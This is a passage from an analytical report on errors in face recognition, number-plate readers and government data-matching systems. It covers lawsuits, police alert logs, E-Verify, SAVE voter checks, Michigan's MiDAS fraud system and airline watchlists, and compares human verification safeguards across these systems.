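The threat of a lawsuit could make officers more careful, but court rulings have been mixed. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan granted summary judgment against Woodruff, ending her case without a trial. In November 2026 Judge Meredith let Osorio's case go ahead.

The two cases had reached different stages. Woodruff had to point to evidence that could persuade a jury, while Osorio does not have to prove anything yet. He could still lose. Ryan Kilmer, the detective he is suing, argues that his own actions broke no clearly established law.

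The cases also differed in what evidence the detective had, which matters for future cases. Osorio says the detective had only a match. In Woodruff's case, the detective also had a witness who had picked her from a line-up. This is weak support because, according to a passage the ACLU quotes from the Michigan ruling, putting a false match in a line-up is "likely to cause the false match to be selected". But Woodruff's own lawyers had not adopted that argument, so the judge did not rule on it.

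If other courts follow the same path, officers will learn that an arrest on a match alone can get them sued, and that adding a line-up greatly reduces that risk, though it does far less to protect the suspect. An officer worried about liability would have reason to spend an hour arranging six photographs, but no extra reason to call the suspect's employer. A court could remove this incentive by ruling that a line-up cannot corroborate the search that supplied the suspect. A plaintiff might win such a ruling by raising the argument that Woodruff's lawyers left out. Dillon's ACLU lawyers do raise it, listing the "tainted" line-up among three defects in the warrant application.

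Payouts have not been an obvious deterrent so far. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, and the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, paid Reid $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Because public bodies made both payments, detectives may worry little about the cost, although being sued is unpleasant even for someone who will not pay the damages. Dillon is also seeking punitive damages from two individuals, which could affect them more directly.

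Detroit offers a rough test of whether the threat of a suit is enough. In 2021, the ACLU sued the city over Robert Williams's arrest, which had already drawn national attention. Detroit police arrested Woodruff less than two years later, while that suit was still pending. The suit may have prevented other arrests, but it did not get the department to stop putting face matches straight into line-ups. The 2024 settlement ended that practice by changing the rules and letting a court enforce them.

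Lawsuits may therefore do more good by producing rules than by deterring detectives. Dillon wants a court to make three Florida agencies adopt policies and training on face recognition. According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, he alleges that the agencies did not require image quality checks, warnings, supervisor approval or rules for line-ups that follow a match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* explains that one of the three, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, runs the search system used by agencies across Florida. Conditions on access to that system could apply to many police forces at once.

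Suing is slow, and it is possible only for people who find out what happened to them before the legal deadline. Robert Williams waited more than four years after his arrest for the settlement. Kimberlee Williams can no longer sue because the three-year limit has passed. Her lawyers have instead written to the three Maryland departments, asking each for an apology and better rules.

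## Logs of live systems where staff check an alert before a stop

Officers using live face recognition, which compares people with a watchlist as they walk past a camera, have seconds or minutes to check a match, whereas police in the wrongful-arrest cases had weeks or months. Operators of live systems usually log alerts, including some that turn out to be wrong, so the logs can show how often a check prevents an error, which lawsuits cannot.

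### From alert to stop

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) mounts cameras on vans and sometimes lampposts. The watchlist is the gallery, and in 2026 it usually held between 17,000 and 19,000 entries. Holgate and Farbey's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) sets out the procedure. The system produces an alert when a face scores above the threshold. A trained "engagement officer" compares the two pictures, considers whether something like poor light could have caused the match, and decides whether to approach the person. If they do, they establish who the person is by asking questions or checking documents or police records.

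Under national guidance from the College of Policing, the system's operator looks at an alert first and passes it to an engagement officer, who makes the final decision. Two people may therefore see the match, but the officer knows that the operator has passed it on, so this check is weaker than the separate verification in the EU's two-person rule.

Under the Met's policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention. They must not approach someone automatically either, but the "general expectation" is that they will speak to the person once they have compared the pictures. The comparison is therefore a fairly weak barrier to a stop, and the main barrier to an arrest is the identity check that follows.

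### The trials of 2016 to 2019

The Met's early trials used the same sequence with a much less reliable system. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials and published an analysis of 42 alerts in 2019. Officers rejected 16 of the alerts as not credible and believed the other 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom eight had been correctly identified and 14 had not.

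If all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught 16 of the 30 false alerts whose outcome is known, or 53%. The real figure may be lower, because nobody stopped the people behind the rejected alerts to check who they were. Fussey and Murray also noticed a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless something was obviously wrong.

### Why false alerts became rare

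False alerts are now a tiny share of the total. The 2026 figures below come from adding up the results of the 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The other figures come from the court judgment, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025), and South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

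| Period | False alerts as a share of all alerts | Faces scanned per false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 87.5% | Not given |
| January to 10 September 2024 | 2.1% | 33,435 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.5% | About 300,000 |
| January to mid-October 2026 | 0.6% | About 270,000 |

In the 2026 period the cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts, of which the Met recorded 17 as false. Officers made about 1,500 arrests. Most of the alerts that did not lead to an arrest were also correct. Watchlists include people such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them to check that they are obeying a court order, then let them go.

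The number of false alerts per face scanned fell by a factor of about eight between the first part of 2024 and 2026. A stricter threshold probably explains much of the fall. The Met required a similarity score of 0.6 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for part of July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July. Changes to its cameras or better watchlist pictures may also have helped, if the Met made them. Better checking by officers cannot explain the fall, because officers check an alert only after the system has produced it.

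The Met prefers to give its error rate per face, which was 0.0003% in the year to September 2025. For someone who has been flagged, the share of alerts that are wrong matters more, and this depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The system's error rate per face was about the same as the Met's, but 100% of its alerts were wrong because it found nobody on the watchlist.

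Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, given the small sample. Assuming everyone at risk of a false alert was equally likely to get one, that is true only if close to half of those at risk were black. This is possible, because the make-up of that group depends on where the Met puts its cameras and who is on its watchlists, but the share of black people in London as a whole is far lower.

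### How many false alerts officers catch

The best evidence on the officers' check comes from the court case. The Met had 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and officers did not approach the person in four of them. On these figures, comparing the pictures prevented a third of the mistaken stops. With only 12 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, so it might be no different from the 53% in the Essex study.

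Both rates are lower than in the laboratory, where untrained volunteers caught 79% of even the hardest false matches. One reason may be that the few false alerts that pass a strict threshold are close look-alikes. Officers also have less time than the volunteers did, and the Met expects them to speak to most people flagged. An officer who doubts a match may still decide to speak to the person.

The identity check after the approach seems to work much better. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says none of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest. The BBC reports that Met officers spoke for less than five minutes to each of the six people they stopped by mistake in the year to September 2025. In a Croydon pilot with fixed cameras, about 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce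 plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* says the pilot's only false alert led to a "brief interaction".

A wrong match is easier to disprove in live recognition than in a search for an unknown suspect, because the watchlist supplies a name and the person stopped can usually show that they have a different one. Robert Williams could not clear himself by proving his name, because he was the man in the licence photograph and the question was whether he was also the man in the shop.

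### Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a community worker who tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past a camera near London Bridge. The system matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson serious injury, and police stopped Thompson.

Officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after looking at a passport photograph on his phone and police records about his brother. According to South West Londoner, the stop lasted 30 minutes.

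Comparing the faces had already made the officers doubt the match, but they continued the stop because they expected Thompson to resolve that doubt. A rule could require officers who doubt a match to check their own records first and to let the person leave if nothing else supports the match. Officers would then sometimes release a wanted person who looks different from an old photograph.

The Met paid Thompson a settlement over the stop. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, also challenged the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, but the High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026. They had argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. The court held that the rules on where, why and for whom police may use the cameras were clear enough. It did not consider whether officers' checks work well. The claimants were raising money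 to challenge the ruling, according to *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition* (O'Brien, 2026).

### Errors that do not reach the log

A false alert that leads to a stop is likely to be recorded, because officers find out who the person is. If officers reject an alert and let the person walk on, or believe it but lose the person in a crowd, the log can only reflect their opinion of whether the match was right.

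The Met's 2026 log divides both true and false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". It lists 49 true alerts as unconfirmed and no false ones. The log does not define "unconfirmed", but the term would fit people whom officers believed to be on the watchlist but never identified. If all 49 alerts were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, which is still far lower than in the early trials. On that reading, more alerts were classified by officers' belief alone than are known to be false.

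The log also has no column for stops, so it does not show how many of the 17 false alerts in 2026 officers caught before a stop. The figures for 2025 come from the court case and the Met's annual report instead. A British government log of cameras at the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, counts incorrect alerts and incorrect "interventions" separately, so subtracting the interventions from the alerts would give the number that staff caught. However, the camera scanned 2,038 faces over three days in November 2025 and produced no alerts.

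South Wales Police have the best record of any large user, after one of the worst starts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of their facial recognition system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. Wales 247 reports that by August 2025 the force had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without a false alert in south Wales. The force has made 93 arrests in more than 150 deployments since 2017, according to Bro Radio's *Facial recognition tech costs £3.5 million*.

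The South Wales system produced no false alerts in 80 deployments. At the Met's 2026 rate per deployment, it would have produced four or five, and the chance of getting none would be about 1%. The difference probably isn't luck, but smaller watchlists or thinner crowds could explain it. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests of the Met's software, a watchlist of 10,000 produced about ten times as many false alerts as one of 1,000.

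Bro Radio reports a slightly different result, five years without an "incorrect intervention", meaning a case where the force sent an officer in response to a false alert. That count would stay at zero even if the system produced false alerts, as long as staff rejected them all. If there were also no false alerts, as the force says, its recent record contains no evidence of how well its officers catch them.

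### Supermarkets in New Zealand

Shops use the same kind of system to spot people they have banned. The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island scanned 225.9 million faces in a trial at 25 stores from February to September 2024, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. That total would include many scans of the same regular customers. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, held an inquiry alongside the trial.

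The system at first produced an alert when it scored two faces as at least 90% similar, and Foodstuffs later raised this threshold to 92.5%. RNZ (2025) reports that two trained staff had to verify each match. Stores could not put children or people thought to be vulnerable on a watchlist, or share their lists with one another.

Staff still approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. One woman wrongly removed from a Rotorua shop took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology was discriminatory. The company blamed human error, which the two-person rule is meant to prevent, so either staff did not follow the rule or two people made the same mistake.

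The inquiry counted 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 and rejected or could not confirm the other 534. If all 534 were false, and the nine known mistakes were the only ones, staff caught about 98% of the system's errors. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 534 may have been banned people who left before staff could check them, and some shoppers sent away by mistake may not have complained.

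Even so, the shops' staff seem to have caught a much larger share of errors than the Met's officers did. The two-person rule may have helped, but the shops' staff may also have had an easier task. Up to 31% of the shops' alerts were wrong, compared with less than 1% of the Met's. As in the laboratory tests with different thresholds, the larger number of errors probably included many obvious ones.

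Webster found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He said in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* that the trial had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, but that other businesses would have to set up their systems properly to stay within the law. Sagen argues in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, that the inquiry's findings on accuracy should worry shoppers more than the coverage suggested.

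### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 with few of these precautions. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using the technology for five years, so no court tested the evidence.

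According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Many watchlist pictures were poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. Staff who received an alert followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have been in all those places, so a weekly count of alerts per entry would have caught the error without anyone looking at the faces. Foodstuffs' ban on sharing watchlists would also have limited the damage to one shop.

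The FTC said Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what staff did about them, so the known errors are mostly those an employee noticed or a customer complained about. A shop with inattentive staff would look more accurate on such a record than one with careful staff, because fewer of its errors would be noticed.

### Number plates

Checking a number-plate reader's alert should be easy, because officers need only compare a few characters with the plate in front of them, which almost anyone can do reliably. When this safeguard fails, it is usually because nobody made the comparison.

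On the night of 30 March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus, which produced the number of a stolen GMC truck. The camera's picture was too dark and blurred to read. The officers in the car radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that a plate with that number was wanted.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the radio exchange and saw Green's car. He followed it and stopped behind it at a red light, but did not read the full plate. Officers ordered Green out at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They did not find the mistake until they compared the plate numbers.

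San Francisco trained its officers to check a plate by eye and confirm that it was wanted before making a stop. The camera crew left the visual check to whoever made the stop, but Kim, who made it, assumed the crew had already checked. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court reversed a ruling for the police and held that a jury should decide whether Kim's assumption was reasonable. The city later settled for $495,000. A rule naming the officer who must read the plate, usually the one making the stop, would make such a misunderstanding less likely.

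Jason Potts, an officer in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018 that about 37% of hits from license plate readers there were misreads. This is one of the few published figures, and newer cameras should do better. It measures the share of hits rather than of all plates scanned. Most scanned cars are not wanted, so even rare misreads can account for many of the hits.

Police can stop the wrong car even when the plate is read correctly. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four children at gunpoint because her car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The officers could have seen the mistake by comparing the state and the type of vehicle. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million.

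Since July 2025, Virginia law has not allowed officers to stop a vehicle on an alert alone. An officer must either have separate grounds for suspicion or confirm that the plate "or identifying characteristics" of the vehicle match the database. Because of the "or" in that phrase, an officer who compared only the plate number would apparently satisfy the rule and could still stop someone in Gilliam's position.

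### Face matching on an officer's phone

Police can use a phone app to run a face search on someone they have already stopped. The Met began a trial of the app with 100 officers in November 2026, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which objects that it allows scans without consent. Officers use the match to help decide whether to believe what the person tells them, rather than whom to approach.

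US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an app called Mobile Fortify since 2025. An officer photographs a person's face, and the app searches government records for a match and returns details such as a name and immigration status. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app, reported that it could draw on about 200 million images. According to an internal document the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

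That gallery is roughly 10,000 times as large as the Met's watchlist. At the one-in-a-million threshold in the earlier examples, each search would return about 200 false matches. Keeping false matches to one in every hundred searches would take a threshold at which images of two different people match only once in 20 billion comparisons. The Department of Homeland Security has said that the app uses a deliberately high threshold, without giving error rates from its use on the street. However, anyone who has entered the country through an airport may well be in the gallery, so it contains the right person more often than in a search for an unknown robber.

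In January 2026, 404 Media reported evidence from an Oregon court case that an officer had scanned the same detained woman twice and the app had returned two different names. At least one was wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that officers could check a result by taking a second photograph and disregarding the result if the names differ. Matching names would not prove the identification correct, because the app could return the same close look-alike both times.

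Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told the committee it treats an apparent match by the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a noncitizen. This is his account of what ICE told the committee, and it does not show how often officers have ignored such evidence.

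An officer can check a birth certificate by looking up its number, asking questions that only the real holder could easily answer, or calling a relative. These checks matter because the certificate has no photograph, so it does not prove that the person holding it is the person it names. None of them depends on the person's face. Treating the app's match as definitive makes them pointless. It would also hide the app's mistakes, because an officer who never accepts contrary evidence has no false match to report.

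## Government data matching and the right to answer before a decision

Government agencies match names, numbers and dates to decide who may keep a benefit, a job, a place on the voter roll or a seat on a flight. Police rarely warn a suspect before an arrest because the suspect might flee or destroy evidence. A benefits office or an election clerk takes less risk by writing to a person before acting, and the recipient often knows the fact that would settle the matter, such as the date they became a citizen. US law has required such a letter for some matches since 1988. Records from other matching systems show how well asking first works and what happens to people who do not answer.

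### The Computer Matching Act

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act, the main US law on the files that federal agencies keep about people. According to the text in the Justice Department's *The Privacy Act of 1974*, an agency may not stop, reduce or refuse a federal benefit because of a match, or take other adverse action, until it has completed these steps:

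1. It independently verifies the information. If the match concerns money, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when.
2. It sends the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them.
3. It waits for the response period to end. The period is 30 days if the benefit programme has not set its own.

If the person doesn't reply, the agency may act, but it should already have confirmed the facts, because the lack of a reply doesn't confirm them.

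The Act does not specify where the confirmation must come from. A clerk could simply ask the office that supplied a record whether the match reported it accurately, which would not catch a mistake in the record itself. Such a check is weaker than independent evidence, as the term is used for police matches. A bank statement or a letter from an employer would be a better test.

This protection has exceptions. The Social Security Administration (1997) tells its staff that an agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of its own senior officials, can waive verification only for information about a person's identity and the benefits another agency has paid them, and only if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. An agency may also act before the notice period ends if waiting could threaten public health or safety, according to the wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Common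 use of VERIFICATION PROCEDURES Clause in Contracts*.

Other matches fall outside the Act. The U.S. Code excludes various tax matches, as well as matches that law enforcement agencies run to gather evidence against a named person already under investigation. The Privacy Act also defines an "individual" as a citizen or a permanent resident, so it does not protect someone in the country on a temporary visa.

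The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies interpreted the Act's scope differently, partly because of unclear guidance from the White House budget office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

The Act mainly covers benefit payments, debts owed to the government and federal payrolls. It was not written for the systems below, whose mistakes are better documented. The rules for these systems differ most in how much the agency must check and how much it leaves to the person flagged.

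### E-Verify and the employer who passes on the message

E-Verify lets employers compare a new employee's details with Social Security and immigration records. An early evaluation done for the government by the research company Westat describes the steps. If immigration records do not confirm that the person may work, a government employee searches further before reporting a mismatch. The employer must then tell the worker about the mismatch in writing. At the time of the evaluation, the worker had ten federal working days to contact the relevant agency. If the worker does nothing, the mismatch becomes a "final nonconfirmation", and the worker can lose the job.

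Westat later estimated that about 0.8% of people entitled to work received a mismatch by mistake, according to the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (2012). About 0.3% contested it successfully and kept their jobs. The other 0.5%, or about five in eight of those wrongly flagged, ended up with a wrong final result.

A further evaluation covered the 2009 fiscal year, when E-Verify handled 8.2 million cases and produced about 189,000 final nonconfirmations. It found that 94% of these were correct. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2019) quotes Westat's estimate that the figure would have been 99% if all workers entitled to work had learned of their mismatches and how to contest them. At the time, workers could learn of a mismatch only from their employers, who did not consistently tell them.

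Those percentages imply about 11,300 wrong final results. With proper notice there would have been about 1,800, so roughly five in six of the errors came from a failure to tell people. The estimate assumes that workers could have proved their status once they knew they had to, which seems reasonable for most citizens but perhaps less so for people with complicated immigration histories.

The two evaluations' estimates differ. A wrong final result for 0.5% of workers would mean roughly 40,000 workers in a year with 8.2 million cases, more than three times the later estimate. The government's records may have improved between the two evaluations, or the difference may come from their methods. Westat had to estimate how many workers were entitled to work, because people who give up on a job rarely leave proof of whether they were.

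More recent figures from NumbersUSA (2023), which campaigns for lower immigration, show that E-Verify clears 98.32% of cases automatically and another 0.17% after a mismatch. About one mismatch in ten ends with the worker cleared. The group says that nobody loses a job automatically and that workers can fix most cases by phone. But the remaining 1.51% includes both people with no right to work and people who had that right and never contested the result, so the share of workers who clear themselves can't be used to work out how many of the others were eligible.

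The National Immigration Forum, which opposes a law requiring every employer to use the system, projected that one would wrongly flag about 98,000 eligible workers a year and bar about 20,000 of them from work. This implies that about 80% of wrongly flagged workers would clear themselves, compared with under 40% in Westat's older estimate. The projection combines error rates from several sources, so the improvement is uncertain.

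### SAVE and the voter rolls

Agencies long used the federal Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, the new version had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

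That is only about one voter in 2,300. But as with face searches, a large share of the flags can be wrong even when few people are flagged. In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's results. It found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens and that the true share was "likely higher", according to Stella's *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The study's lead author, Jack Friedman, said SAVE could confirm that most voters were citizens, but a flag was "not necessarily a conclusive, reliable finding".

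The study put the share of voters flagged at 0.018%, less than half the share implied by the government's figures, so the two counts must cover different voters or define a flag differently. If 22% of the 28,635 people in the government's count were citizens, that would be about 6,300 people.

The mistakes seem to happen because SAVE can go on listing people as noncitizens after they have naturalised. The Texas Tribune reported that Frank Phillips, the elections administrator in Denton County, Texas, checked four flagged voters and found that all had become citizens, one only a month before and the others between 2020 and 2023. Running the same search again would repeat this mistake, while a passport or a naturalisation certificate would correct it.

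In 2019, Texas announced that 95,000 registered voters might not be citizens. Many were naturalised citizens flagged because of outdated records (The Texas Tribune, 2025), and the state settled a lawsuit over the list.

| Place | Flagged by SAVE | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 of about 18 million voters | Nearly 600 were citizens; the state referred 117 others for investigation |
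| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 had already shown the state proof of citizenship |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 137, of whom 60 had voted | Of those 60, 52 were citizens and 8 were not |

Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that the Maricopa county attorney investigated all 60 files and that 87% of those flags were wrong. The 60 were not typical of everyone flagged, because they were selected for having voting records and citizens are more likely than noncitizens to have voted. But even if the other 77 people flagged were all noncitizens, 38% of the county's flags would have been wrong, well above the 22% in the national study.

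Some of the flags were right. Three of the eight noncitizens in Maricopa had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Votebeat found that local officials in Texas had registered some noncitizens by mistake, so even a correct flag does not show that a person broke the law.

### Texans who did not reply

In October 2025 Texas sent its 2,724 names to the counties and told them to investigate. A county could send a voter a notice asking for proof of citizenship. If no proof arrived within 30 days, the county cancelled the voter's registration, although anyone who later produced proof could have their registration restored immediately, according to Marfa Public Radio (2025).

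The state told reporters that it had not made an easier check before sending out the list, which was to compare it with records from the Texas Department of Public Safety. Hundreds of the people on the list had registered to vote through the department, which issues driving licences, requires proof of citizenship or lawful presence, and keeps copies of the documents. Travis County's registrar, Celia Israel, asked the state to make the comparison for the county's 97 flagged voters, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The county investigated them before posting any notices.

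In July 2026, about nine months after the list went out, Texas told counties to immediately reinstate any voters they had removed who had already shown the department proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). These voters had provided proof before anyone asked about their citizenship, but they could still lose their registration by missing a letter.

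The state's elections director, Christina Adkins, could not yet say how many people this affected. She partly defended the federal data, saying that most of it was "consistent with what DPS had", according to The Fulcrum. That could be true even with a 22% error rate, and it does not help a citizen whose record was among the inconsistent ones.

Contreras (2026) reports in *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* that by September the state had confirmed that nearly 600 of those flagged were citizens and had referred 117 people for investigation. That leaves about 2,000 people, many of whom were presumably noncitizens who had never voted. Others may have been citizens who moved, overlooked the letter or took it for a scam. Declare replaced 2,724 with 117 in its tracker of noncitizen voting, which is sensible for counting suspected illegal votes. But 117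 is not the number of correct flags, nor is 600 the number of wrong ones.

Phillips, the Denton administrator, feared that notices would not reach voters or that voters would not respond. "If they are citizens, their registration is going to get canceled," he told Votebeat. Voters can be reinstated if they prove their citizenship, which limits the harm for those who find out in time, but someone who learns of the cancellation at a polling station may not have a passport with them.

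Federal law gives some protection by barring states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. The Trump administration and Republican state officials argue that the ban should not apply to noncitizens, who had no right to register. Their argument works for people already confirmed to be noncitizens, but nobody knows which flagged people are noncitizens until someone checks. The ban keeps states from cancelling registrations in bulk and learning afterward who was a citizen, when little time is left to correct mistakes.

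A federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE in June 2026, ruling that it broke privacy law, but the Supreme Court let it resume in September while the case continued. The majority stressed that the law allows checks on individual voters during those 90 days. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, wrote that the majority had not considered the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

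### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported. If the two differed, it could issue a finding of fraud "without any human intervention", as a lawyer for claimants told Michigan Public (2015). Fraud findings rose to over 26,000 in 2014, more than five times the usual number. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a claimant accused of taking $1,000 too much would owe $5,000 in repayment and penalty, plus interest.

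The errors were generally wrong conclusions drawn from the right person's records, rather than false matches in the usual sense. The case is still useful here because the state reviewed both findings made by the computer alone and findings made with some staff involvement.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |

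The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). The agency was then about halfway through reviewing some 28,000 such cases. Testimony in Maryland General Assembly records cites a wider review of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone, 85% of which were wrong.

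Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often, but we can't tell from this how many errors staff caught, because the figures count only findings of fraud and not the accusations staff rejected. If staff had received the same mixture of cases as the computer and upheld every true case of fraud, they would have had to reject about 94% of the false ones to bring the share of wrong findings down from 93% to 47.5%. Staff may have done so, but it is at least as likely that they handled different kinds of cases.

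The 47.5% figure is more useful for designing a review because it shows how often an agency can be wrong even with people involved. The agency explained that 72% of those reversals involved wages it had averaged over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of its 13 weeks, so the claims for the last seven weeks would look fraudulent. Staff who saw only the averaged figure had no way to notice the error. The Computer Matching Act's requirement to confirm when the person had the income would have caught it, but the Act covers matches that use federal records, and MiDAS was comparing the state's own claims with employers' reports.

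One claimant, Martin, had a part-time employer who paid every two weeks, and mistakenly divided each payment in half to fill in the weekly form. The employer reported the actual pay for each week, and the computer treated the difference as fraud. Clearing it up took a year and a half, according to Northern Express. A phone call asking why the figures differed might have settled it in minutes.

Many claimants lost their right to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time. The computer also reopened claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, and addresses from 2007 were often out of date by 2014. Meanwhile, the state could take money from people's wages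 and tax refunds.

The appeals that went ahead allow a rough test of whether silence was a sign of guilt. The agency's fraud findings survived in only 8% of them. If innocent people usually appealed and guilty people usually didn't, the findings nobody appealed should have held up much better. Yet when the state reviewed the computer's findings more broadly, only 7% survived. The two groups overlap and the reviews may have used different standards, but the figures don't support treating silence as a sign of guilt.

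Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a later law requires a person to verify each finding, according to the AI Incident Database. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that the people wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Airline watchlists

GAO's *Aviation Security* describes how airlines themselves once checked passengers against the US government's terrorist watchlists, looking for identical or similar names. They had to include similar names because someone on a watchlist might book under a variation, but this also flagged innocent travellers with common names.

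The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over checking passengers against terrorist watch lists between 2009 and 2010, through its Secure Flight programme. Airlines must now collect each passenger's full name, birth date and sex, and TSA compares all three with the lists before the airline issues a boarding pass. Officials said 99% of passengers would be able to print a boarding pass at home, according to Federal News Network. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the additional details had enabled TSA to minimise false matches, according to Nextgov's *TSA improves program to check airline passengers against terrorist list* (2009).

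These accounts do not give the number of false matches before and after the change, but it should have reduced them greatly. Adults' birth dates are spread over about 50 years, or 18,000 days, so a traveller who shares a listed person's name has roughly a 1 in 18,000 chance of also sharing the exact birth date. If the system accepted any date within a year of the listed one, to allow for errors in the list, the chance would be about 1 in 25. Also checking sex adds little, since a first name usually indicates it.

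A birth date is independent evidence here because sharing a name does not make two people more likely to share a birth date. The check also happens before anyone contacts the traveller, so adding a good identifier to the match protects even people who would never have opened a letter.

GAO notes that people who have a similar name and birth date to someone on the list can still face delays. They can apply to a Department of Homeland Security redress programme. If the department agrees that they are not the person on the list, TSA adds them to a Cleared List, and GAO reported in 2014 that the system then clears them nearly 100% of the time. The programme could not do the same for travellers flagged by TSA's intelligence-based rules, because those rules target a type of person rather than a name.

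The remedy is available only after a traveler's first disrupted trip, and only to people who apply. Warning people beforehand would be hard to reconcile with a secret watchlist, since it would tell real suspects they were on it. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies about watchlist problems, some concerning misidentified Americans, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

### Must the agency verify, or must the person object?

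| System | Check before the person has to respond | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Matching Act | Agency verifies the facts | Agency may act on verified facts |
| E-Verify | Government employee searches immigration records | Mismatch becomes final |
| SAVE in Texas | County investigation, which varied | Registration cancelled after 30 days |
| MiDAS, automated cases | None | Fraud finding and penalty stand |
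| Airline watchlists | Computer compares birth date and sex | Delays may recur on later flights |

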